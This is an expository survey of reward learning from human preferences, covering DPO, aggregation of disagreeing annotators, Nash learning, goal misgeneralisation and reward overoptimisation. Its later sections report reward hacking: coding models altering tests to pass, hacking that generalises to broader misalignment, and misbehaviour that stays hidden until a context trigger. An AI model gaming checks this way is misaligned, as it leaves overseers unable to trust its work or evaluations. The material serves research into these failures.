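DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, but it still assumes that one score explains people's choices. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any Bradley-Terry score corresponds to some policy, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect the comparisons. DPO can therefore express the same preferences as a reward model, and it has the same difficulty with preferences that no single score fits.

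### What forced choice does to a missing preference

Suppose the courier firm hires an expert with the dispatcher's preferences and asks her to pick one plan from each pair. She picks Fast over Fast-minus 90 per cent of the time. She has no preference between Careful and either of these plans, but the form requires a choice, so she picks Careful half of the time. The firm collects the same number of comparisons for each of the three pairs and fits the single score that best matches her choices.

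| Comparison | Expert's choices | Prediction of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast over Fast-minus | 90% | 76% |
| Fast over Careful | 50% | 64% |
| Careful over Fast-minus | 50% | 64% |

The best-fitting scores are 0.58 for Fast, 0 for Careful and −0.58 for Fast-minus. They imply that the expert prefers Fast to Careful and Careful to Fast-minus, though the expert has neither preference. They also understate the expert's one actual preference, for Fast over Fast-minus. Fast would need to lead Fast-minus by 2.2 to match the 90 per cent, but no single score can keep Fast ahead of Fast-minus and also put Careful level with both, so the fit spreads the error across all three comparisons.

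Asking the expert more questions would not help, because these percentages are already exact. Asking a different mix of questions changes the errors without removing them. If the firm collects ten times as many comparisons of Fast with Fast-minus as of each other pair, the best score predicts 88 per cent for that pair, which is nearly right. But it then predicts that she picks Fast over Careful 73 per cent of the time.

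Training then magnifies a preference for speed over care that the expert never stated. With β at 0.1 and a reference that picks each plan equally often, training on the scores in the table produces a courier that chooses Fast 99.7 per cent of the time and Careful 0.3 per cent.

The questionnaire affects how much of this a developer can notice. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale that allows a tie with the eight-point scale Anthropic used for early versions of its chatbot Claude, which forced raters to favor one response. He reports that almost everyone then reduces the ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" for the Bradley-Terry loss. A tie option still doesn't distinguish two equally good plans from two incomparable ones, so developers would need another label to record that difference.

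### Pooling people who disagree

One person's missing preferences are one obstacle to a single score. Another is that developers usually combine many people's answers without including in the reward model's input who gave each one.

Suppose three quarters of users give answer X a utility of 1 and answer Y a utility of 0, while the other quarter give X a utility of 0 and Y a utility of 10. Each person chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. Y has the higher average utility, 2.5 against 0.75. But members of the majority pick X 73 per cent of the time, and members of the minority almost never do. X therefore wins about 55 per cent of the pooled comparisons (0.75 × 0.73) and gets the higher fitted score.

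The minority cares ten times as much, but however strong their preference, they can at most choose Y in every comparison. If Y were worth only 2 to the minority, X would have the higher average, 0.75 against 0.5, and would win about 58 per cent of the comparisons. Raising Y's value to the minority from 2 to 6 would triple Y's average but change X's share of the comparisons by only about three percentage points.

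No algorithm can recover the average from these data alone. A population in which everyone values X above Y by 0.19 would also pick X 55 per cent of the time. Its pooled comparisons would be identical to those of the first population, whose average favours Y. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove more generally that, even when people choose without error and every pair is compared an unlimited number of times, every algorithm gets the order of the average utilities wrong for some population.

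Their motivating example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on these users' comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to pay for college.

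It is less clear that the average is the right standard. Utilities from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem have no common scale across people. The Bradley-Terry model supplies one by measuring how reliably a person chooses, but this is a questionable measure of how much she cares. The model will assign larger differences in utility to a careful annotator than to a careless one, even if they care equally about an answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Pell Grant example is persuasive because we have independent reasons to think the grant matters more to the students who need it.

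### A voting rule nobody chose

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule, rather than by the average. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO's implied scores follow the same order.

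The Borda count and the average give the same order if individual differences act like random noise that is independent and of the same kind for each answer. That is plausible when the differences come from inattention, but not in the Pell Grant example, where one answer divides people much more than the alternatives do. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores can order some answers wrongly even when most people favour the answer with the higher average in every pair.

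Borda counts reward answers that few people dislike. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equal groups who judge summaries.

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins 50.3 per cent of its comparisons with each of the others, so the fitted score ranks it first. A margin that small would be hard to detect in real data. It is also debatable whether a medium summary is a bad outcome, since a developer might welcome an answer that nobody hates.

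The dependence on which answers people happened to compare is harder to defend. Shirali and colleagues give a case with two equal groups. The first group values three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the averages are 4.5, 5 and 4. If the third answer makes up 2 per cent of the answers in the data, the fitted score ranks the second answer above the first. If it makes up 4 per cent, the order reverses. This happens because the first two answers are nearly tied, but the first does better against the third, so a small increase in the third answer's share is enough to put the first ahead. Unlimited data does not remove the effect, because it comes from the proportions of the answers in the data.

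They also used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. They estimated each political group's utilities for the four possible answers from its replies, then calculated which answer a fitted score would rank first. The third answer on the scale ranked first, though it was no group's favourite and "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A modest change in how alternatives were sampled changed which answer ranked first. The opinions were real, but respondents did not compare pairs of answers, and no model was trained.

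A voting rule also gives voters reasons to vote strategically. An annotator who wants X to win can report that its closest rival, Y, is worse than a third answer that has no chance of winning, which lowers Y's Borda count. Developers cannot avoid such problems just by picking another rule. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions.

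### Finding the disagreement

A developer who suspects that the data mixes different standards can have the reward model output a range of scores for each answer instead of one. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this *distributional preference learning* and tested it on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some annotators judged which answer was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The combined data does not show which question each annotator was answering.

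The test used pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one.

| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Picks the more helpful answer on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
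| Distributional, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional and cautious, both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The standard model trained on both kinds of data learned a compromise and still scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time. The distributional model did slightly worse with its average score. Using a score near the bottom of each answer's range instead cut the rate to 13.4 per cent with almost no loss of helpfulness, because it penalises answers that look good by one standard and terrible by the other. The experiment measured which answers the reward models scored higher, and did not use those models to train a chatbot.

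The spread of the scores can also warn that the comparisons depend on information the reward model lacks. In one version of the method, differences between answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77 per cent in the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent when the two were combined; the missing information accounted for the rest.

Recording who gave each answer provides more information than a range of scores. Shirali and colleagues show that even a second answer from the same person allows an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of user judges every pair, a corrected version of DPO can find the policy with the best average, but it can learn only from pairs on which all the types agree. They prove that no direct method like DPO can use the other pairs and still guarantee finding that policy. The alternative is to train a separate reward model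 for each type, which takes more resources. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work that infers the types from the answers, and notes that two-way choices may contain too little information for this, which is a reason to offer annotators a third option.

### Cycles, and how much detail the reward model sees

Pooling can also produce a cycle even when each person's ranking is consistent, as the Marquis de Condorcet observed in the eighteenth century. Suppose three equal groups rank three answers. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

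*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this cycle to study how reward models fail. To match the two-thirds preference rate, each answer's score would have to exceed the next one's by log 2, or 0.69. The three differences would then add up to 2.08, but score differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best fit therefore gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50 per cent for every comparison.

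They measure failure by *excess loss*, the amount by which the reward model's loss exceeds that of an ideal predictor that knows the true percentage for every pair. In the cycle, the ideal predictor has a loss of 0.637 per comparison and a reward model that scores all three options equally has a loss of 0.693, so the excess is about 0.057.

Their main result divides the excess loss exactly into two parts. A reward model first turns each answer into a list of numbers, its *representation*, and then computes the score from that list, so two answers with the same representation must get the same score. The first part, the *embedding loss*, is the information lost when different answers share a representation. The second part, the *agreement cost*, is how far the best available score, or whatever score the developer has fitted, departs from the preferences that the representations preserve.

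Suppose the representation maps A and C to the same point, so the score must tie them, although two thirds of people prefer C. B loses to A two thirds of the time and beats C two thirds of the time, so on average it ties with the merged pair. The preferences that remain after merging are all 50 per cent. A score fits these perfectly, so all of the excess loss is embedding loss. If the representation instead distinguishes all three answers, the cycle appears in the preferences and all of the excess is agreement cost.

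Dong and colleagues prove that, as a representation gains detail while keeping its earlier distinctions, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. The agreement cost is at least proportional to the square of how far the leads around triplets of answers are from summing to zero. Triplets count less when one of their comparisons is lopsided. The same division applies to DPO.

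They tested this on simulated preferences and three real data sets. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, Sushi their rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench human judgements of conversations with chatbots. For each data set, they used ready-made language models to represent the items and varied how much of the representation the reward model could use. On all three, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the representation became more detailed. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which they take as evidence that a richer representation can make a reward model worse.

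That conclusion goes further than the theory supports. Adding detail while keeping every earlier distinction cannot make a perfectly fitted score worse, because the score need not depend on the new detail. In the three-answer cycle, the total loss is 0.057 with either representation, and the extra detail only moves loss from one part to the other. If the total does rise when detail is added this way, the cause must be an imperfect fit or some restriction on the scores. The DPO tests, for instance, used one policy throughout and averaged its implied scores within groups of similar answers, instead of refitting it at each level of detail.

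The division is still useful for diagnosis. If most of the loss is embedding loss, a better reward model will help, as the extra measurements did for Oprea and Bâra. If most of the loss is agreement cost and the fit is good, a larger model with the same single output won't help. The developer then has to change the kind of output or find out who disagrees.

Dong and colleagues also ask whether training the representation and the score together would find a good balance by itself. In their model of repeated training, each round makes high-scoring answers more common in the next round's data. Neither source of loss is guaranteed to shrink, and the process can stabilize only if every answer left in the data has the same score. In a ten-round simulation, the total loss grew. But their update lacks the penalty that standard RLHF uses to keep the policy close to a reference, so it is a poor guide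 to where standard training stabilizes.

### Learning preferences without a score

A developer can train a model that takes two answers and predicts how often people prefer the first, instead of scoring each answer separately. This *preference model* can represent any set of percentages, including those in the cycle and the courier expert's choices. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a model of this general kind, on the grounds that a scalar reward forces a complete ranking on judgements that may not have one.

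Without scores, however, the policy has nothing to maximise directly. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats training as a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The aim is

max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

which is the policy that does best against its toughest opponent. At the solution, the *Nash equilibrium*, no other policy wins more than half of the comparisons. In the three-answer cycle, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time. A policy that always gives A would lose two thirds of its comparisons to one that always gives C.

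This approach handles the courier expert well. It excludes Fast-minus, because Fast never does worse than Fast-minus and beats it in a direct comparison. Every mixture of Fast and Careful is an equilibrium, so the method returns a set of acceptable policies and leaves open only the choice between Fast and Careful, as the expert did.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) does when applying the method to image generators. The penalty selects one equilibrium, and the reference determines the balance between Fast and Careful. With a reference that picks each plan equally often and a weak penalty of 0.05, the courier chooses Fast 51 per cent of the time, Careful 48 per cent and Fast-minus 1 per cent. If the reference favoured Fast, the courier would too. This is less arbitrary than leaving the balance to an accident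 of fitting, but someone still has to choose the reference.

Nash learning does not solve the problem of minorities with strong preferences. X wins 55 per cent of the pooled comparisons with Y, so without a penalty the equilibrium is to answer X every time, just as under a single score. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes the equilibrium policy as one that "cannot be uniformly outperformed". That guarantee covers only winning comparisons, regardless of how much anyone gains or loses.

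Comparing answers in pairs also takes more computation, since ten answers need only ten scores but form 45 pairs. A developer can reduce this by giving each answer a position on a plane and computing every preference from two positions. This can still represent cycles, since three answers spaced equally around a circle can each beat the next one. The game is harder to solve than an ordinary maximisation because each policy's best move depends on the other's, and simple updates can cycle without converging. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) develops an algorithm for this problem and measures progress by the *duality gap*, which reaches zero only at an equilibrium. A policy that must randomise will also give different users different answers to the same question, which may be fine for poems but unacceptable for medical advice.

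How much a developer gains depends on how often real preferences form cycles. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* acknowledges that researchers have long disputed whether individuals have cyclic preferences, though groups can have them even when no individual does. If cycles are rare and weak, the extra effort helps little, except where incomparable options matter.

### The case against preferences as a target

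*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues, argues that preferences represent human values poorly, which is a problem even before anyone fits a score to them. Someone may prefer one answer because it is kinder and another because it is more accurate, but the choice doesn't record the reason in either case. A person's values may also be incommensurable, in which case no utility function represents them. The paper also argues that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, and that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences should count. It proposes that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a general assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate and agree on those standards.

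Lambert reaches a similar view of the theory on practical grounds in *The Nature of Preferences*. Annotators' preferences drift while they work and depend on how the screen presents the choices, which casts doubt on using the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to justify a single score. But he also observes that most developers use RLHF to improve a model's performance on particular skills, and rarely check how well the result matches anyone's values.

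That observation suggests one reply to the critics. A score can teach a model to write clearer explanations without fully representing anyone's values, and people mostly agree on such tasks. The reply is much weaker for the Pell Grant, where the score determines whose interests count.

Another reply is that the argument from incommensurable values counts against a single utility function but not against preferences, since a set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some pairs of options unranked. This reply doesn't answer the objection that choices omit people's reasons.

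Developers also have to train the model on the agreed standards. If annotators judge which answer better fits the role of an assistant, they are again making comparisons, and they will sometimes disagree or find two answers incomparable. But they may well disagree less than if they were asked which answer they like. Developers already do some of this. Lambert describes several pages of instructions that OpenAI gave its annotators in 2022 on how to rank answers for being helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI wrote that standard itself, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate it.

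## How trained agents behave where the reward leaves the choice open

Suppose a firm trains its courier in a town where the shortest road is always also the smoothest. The firm rewards the courier for each parcel that arrives intact, which is exactly what it wants. A courier that learns to take short roads and one that learns to take smooth roads will earn the same reward on every trip. If the firm then sends them to a town with cobbled shortcuts, the courier that takes short roads will break parcels.

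The firm's reward was correct, but training left open how the courier would behave in the second town. If the firm had rewarded speed alone, the reward itself would have been wrong, because it would favour a cobbled shortcut in any town. The broken parcels alone don't show which fault caused them, but the two faults need different repairs. Training in more varied towns can fix the first, but if the reward is wrong, more training only makes the courier better at pursuing the wrong goal.

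### What settles an open choice

Once the courier earns the full reward, training can't increase that reward by changing its behavior. The habit the courier has by then depends on the learning algorithm, the model it started from and the data.

A very small model is enough to show all three influences. Suppose the courier scores each road as

score = a × shortness + b × smoothness,

and training adjusts a and b until good roads score 1 and bad roads score 0. In the first town, good roads have shortness 1 and smoothness 1, and bad roads have 0 for both. Any a and b that add up to 1 therefore fit perfectly. If both start at zero, the standard algorithm, gradient descent, raises them equally and stops at 0.5 each. If a starts at 1 and b at 0, the model already fits, so training changes nothing and the courier considers only shortness.

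The learned weights also depend on the strength of each signal. Suppose the model receives shortness as 3 instead of 1 for a good road. Starting from zero, gradient descent now stops at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so shortness contributes 0.9 of the score and smoothness 0.1. In the second town, the cobbled shortcut scores 0.9 and the smooth detour 0.1. Adding cobbled shortcuts to the training data, with a correct score of 0, would reduce a to zero.

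Theorists call this selection *implicit regularisation*. Zhao (2026) devotes a chapter of *From Approximation to Emergence* to it and notes that writing the same model with different parameters changes which solution training favours. Large neural networks are much harder to analyse, so most of the evidence about them comes from experiments.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this failure in simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers later placed it at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles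 competently.

This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the reward. The reward was correct in every level, but in training the agent earned the same amount for reaching the coin as for reaching the end.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The levels already varied in many other ways, but that hadn't helped because the coin was always at the end of the level. Other cases, such as a maze game, needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of the maze, then spread the cheese over a larger and larger region around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

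In another maze, the researchers rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Nothing in training made either choice correct, so whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designer wanted lines or yellow objects. The agent's preference for colour over shape came from the network and the learning algorithm.

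Later work confirmed and refined the CoinRun result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, and the agent then collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it 55.50 per cent of the time, and the small difference may only reflect greater skill at staying alive.

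*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the dangerous situation more generally as one where the true goal and a substitute for it require different behaviour in very few training levels but in most levels after deployment. Suppose an agent pursuing the substitute loses 10 points in each level where the two differ. If they differ in 1 per cent of training levels, the agent loses an average of 0.1 points per level, and training may barely correct the mistake. If they differ in 90 per cent of levels after deployment, it loses an average of 9 points per level.

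### Reward models that learn the wrong feature

The CoinRun agent had a correct reward. When developers learn the reward from comparisons, the comparisons can leave the reward itself open.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied this with three simulated robot tasks. They wrote a true reward for each task, used it to label 52,326 comparisons and fitted a reward model to the labels. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

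| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the rewards caused the failures rather than the later training.

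In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a low signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's, when it should have favoured a short distance. The two measures are equal in front of the mouth and at it. But 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the distance is 10 while the signed difference is −10, so the learned reward is higher there than at the mouth. The robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

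The comparisons were correct, but they were consistent with both rewards, and the fitting process happened to select the wrong one. The policy then trained on that reward, so more practice could not help it. New comparisons that included a spoon behind the head could have helped.

Tien and colleagues found that some reward models with over 99 per cent accuracy on unseen comparisons still produced bad policies. High accuracy did not reliably predict a good policy because those comparisons came from the same kinds of attempts as the training data. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as the angles of the robot's joints, greatly improved performance on the reaching task, but the designer has to know which inputs are irrelevant.

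Reward models for language have similar faults. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote chatbot answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while keeping the rest as similar as they could. They tested four reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. The models' choices conflicted with the majority of human judges in 39.4 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The reward models did worse than chance on jargon and vagueness.

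The training data explains some of this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, the annotators chose the one with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. A reward model can exploit even a weak tendency like this. But a strong preference for a feature isn't always an error. The models also favoured answers laid out as lists, and the human judges mostly agreed.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost, but this reduced the rate of conflict only to 32.5 per cent. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, instead penalise any correlation between the score and a list of suspected shortcuts, and report better accuracy on unfamiliar comparisons. Someone has to draw up that list, and if people sometimes have good reason to want a longer answer, penalising length could make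 the reward wrong.

### Higher scores, worse answers

Small faults in a reward model matter more as a policy gets better at finding high scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller *proxy* reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

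The two methods were reinforcement learning and *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both, the proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose and then fell.

They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

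where α and β depend on the proxy and its data. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and returns to its starting level when d is 5. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 samples. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Under reinforcement learning, the formula was R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and falls.

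Random errors in the proxy do not fully explain the fall in quality. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise with the same variance as the quality. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. For quality to decline, the proxy's errors must be worse among the answers it scores highest.

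Gao and colleagues also found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data raised the gold scores. A KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point. They warned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

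Overoptimization also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods. The study measured quality by GPT-4's judgements, and the decline in quality remained after a correction for length.

How far a developer can safely optimise also depends on how much data the proxy has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

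√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The idea behind the formula is that optimisation resembles picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve, where each further improvement takes far more draws than the last. They tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters, and it explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation.

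Under the formula, the achievable gain grows slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the gain by only about 41 per cent. Doubling the gain achievable with a thousand comparisons would take a trillion. The formula also suggests increasing K as log M grows, since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimising.

All these experiments use another model as a stand-in for true quality. That model can also have faults. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan tried a similar set-up and found that enough optimisation could exploit the "true" reward model too. The curves reliably show how a small model departs from a larger one, but they are weaker evidence about where human judgements would peak.

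### Small average errors and large losses

A reward model can be almost perfect on average and still lead to a terrible policy. Suppose a language model's answers to a prompt have true rewards between 0 and 1. One answer in ten is good and worth 0.9, nearly all the others are mediocre and worth 0.5, and one in 10,000 is nonsense worth 0. The reward model gives the nonsense answers a 1 but scores every other answer correctly, so its average squared error is only 0.0001.

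The table shows what happens when the developer samples more answers and returns the one with the highest learned reward.

| Answers sampled | Chance of returning the nonsense | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

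The first hundred samples mostly help the developer find a good answer, but further samples mostly make the system more likely to select an answer that the reward scores wrongly. The measured error stays at 0.0001 because it is averaged over the original model's answers, not over the answers the system returns after optimisation.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can lose about √(nε²) compared with a good policy, where ε² is the reward model's average squared error, so the possible loss keeps growing with n. In their experiments on school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as they drew more answers.

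If the learned reward is nearly right about every answer, the answer it scores highest is again guaranteed to be nearly the best. For example, if no error exceeds 0.05, that answer can be at most 0.1 worse than the best one, because its learned reward can be at most 0.05 too high and the best answer's at most 0.05 too low. But a language model can produce far too many answers for anyone to check them all.

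A developer who knows only the average error can instead limit how much training can raise the probability of any answer. If the limit is a factor of 50, the nonsense, which started at 0.01 per cent, can reach at most 0.5 per cent. Huang and colleagues' sampling method imposes such a limit, and they prove that drawing more answers never lowers its performance below a guaranteed level.

The usual KL penalty is a weaker safeguard. In the example, moving entirely to the nonsense answer has a KL divergence of 9.2, the logarithm of 10,000. The best policy gives that answer 0.7 per cent of the time when the penalty weight β is 0.05, and 96 per cent of the time when β is 0.01. The *χ² divergence* averages how many times likelier the new policy's choices have become and subtracts 1, so it is 9,999 for the same move.

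A developer who uses these limits to keep the policy away from rare answers will also miss an excellent answer if it is one in 10,000. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this trade-off entirely, because the available information can be insufficient to tell an accurate reward for a rare excellent answer from an inflated reward for a rare bad one.

For agents that take many steps, limiting each action may not be enough. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a good proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. In the paper's traffic simulation, the true reward was a short total commute and the proxy was average speed. Self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's entry ramps, so cars already on the motorway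 moved faster while those on the ramps never arrived. The proxy was wrong here, and it looked right only because human drivers do not block ramps this way.

They prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here r is the correlation, both gains are in standard deviations, and χ² compares how often the two policies take each action in each state. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 2. If χ² is 4, the true reward must improve by at least (2 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1. If χ² is 16, the bound is −0.5, so the true reward may have fallen.

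Considering states as well as actions made a large difference in a simulation of insulin treatment, where the proxy reward put too much weight on cost. Giving slightly smaller doses is only a small change in the agent's actions at any one moment, but over time it takes the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

| Training in the insulin simulation | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
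| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 |
| Proxy with a KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy with a χ² penalty on states and actions | −47.6 |

For a chatbot that gives single answers, the χ² penalty scored 16.94, only slightly better than the KL penalty at 16.81. The base policy scored 16.37.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, establish conditions under which a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective over outcomes will end in catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and yields valuable results. The table of sampled answers shows the same pattern on a small scale, with moderate search doing best. How far the theorem applies to real systems depends on whether its conditions hold and whether people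 keep the objective fixed after they see it going wrong.

### One reward, several lessons

A programming model that is rewarded for passing tests may get that reward by altering the tests. A reward that can be earned this way is wrong, and it also leaves open what the model learns from it. The model might learn to alter tests, to break rules whenever doing so increases its reward, or to do whatever the prompt permits. All three earn the same reward in training but lead to very different behaviour in other tasks.

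The training prompt can influence what a model learns from the same reward. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Anthropic reported that training with the same reward generalised differently depending on how the prompt framed the hacking. A plausible explanation is that a model that alters the tests is practising disobedience if the prompt forbids it, whereas the same act is compatible with following instructions if the prompt permits it.

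Developers can tell a model to misbehave during training so that it behaves better afterwards, a technique called *inoculation prompting*. The model is still rewarded for altering tests, but the technique is meant to limit the harm by changing what the model learns from doing so.

The containment may be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave bad behaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a February 2026 post by Maxime Riché and a co-author, describes a related measurement problem. If every training prompt gives permission to alter tests, a model may learn to alter them only when it sees that permission. It would then pass an evaluation that leaves the permission out, and a developer could wrongly conclude that the bad tendency has gone.

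Two things always occurred together in training, as the coin and the end of the level did, so the data did not determine what the model would do when they occurred separately. An evaluation should therefore include prompts that resemble the training prompts as well as ordinary ones, though it can still miss a trigger nobody thought of.

### Do language models have a utility function?

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, studies whether language models develop values that nobody specified. It tests whether a single utility function can account for models' choices across many scenarios, and considers whether models value gambles by their expected utility. It reports that more capable models have more coherent stated preferences.

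A model that has to answer A or B will appear to have complete preferences, as the courier expert did. Repeating the question does not necessarily reveal that the model lacks a preference between them, because the wording may push it towards the same answer each time.

Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first, regardless of what the options are. If the experimenter takes the pairs from a fixed list and never changes the order, the model's choices will form a complete and consistent ranking. If the experimenter shows each pair in both orders and averages the results, the model will pick each option 50 per cent of the time and seem indifferent between all of them.

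The absence of cycles is also weaker evidence of coherence than it seems. If a coin toss decided the winner of each pair, three quarters of triplets would still have a consistent order on average, because only two of the eight possible sets of results form a cycle. The results of a coherence test need to be compared with a chance baseline of this kind.

A better test for missing preferences is to look for the courier expert's pattern, a clear preference for Fast over Fast-minus but an even split between Careful and each of the other two. No single score fits that pattern. If a model still shows it when the experimenter changes the wording and the order, that suggests a gap in its preferences.

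Forced choice alone does not obviously explain why coherence would increase with capability. More capable models might have more settled values. They might also be better at reproducing the rankings implicit in human writing, or at recognising the same question in different words. Either skill would make their answers more consistent without showing that settled values guide their behaviour.

Even in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues had to run further experiments to show that the agent was moving right rather than heading for the wall at the end. They also found that the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that predicts future reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. A utility function fitted to a language model's answers could likewise describe those answers well without being a goal inside the model. Researchers can test whether it describes more than the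 answers by using it to predict what the model does in practical tasks that weren't used to fit it.

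## Learning several rewards at once

An expert who has to pick a winner from every pair cannot report that she has no preference. Drago and colleagues therefore let the expert say that the first option is better, that it is worse, that the two are equal, or that they are incomparable. From these labels, the researchers try to recover several reward functions instead of a single score.
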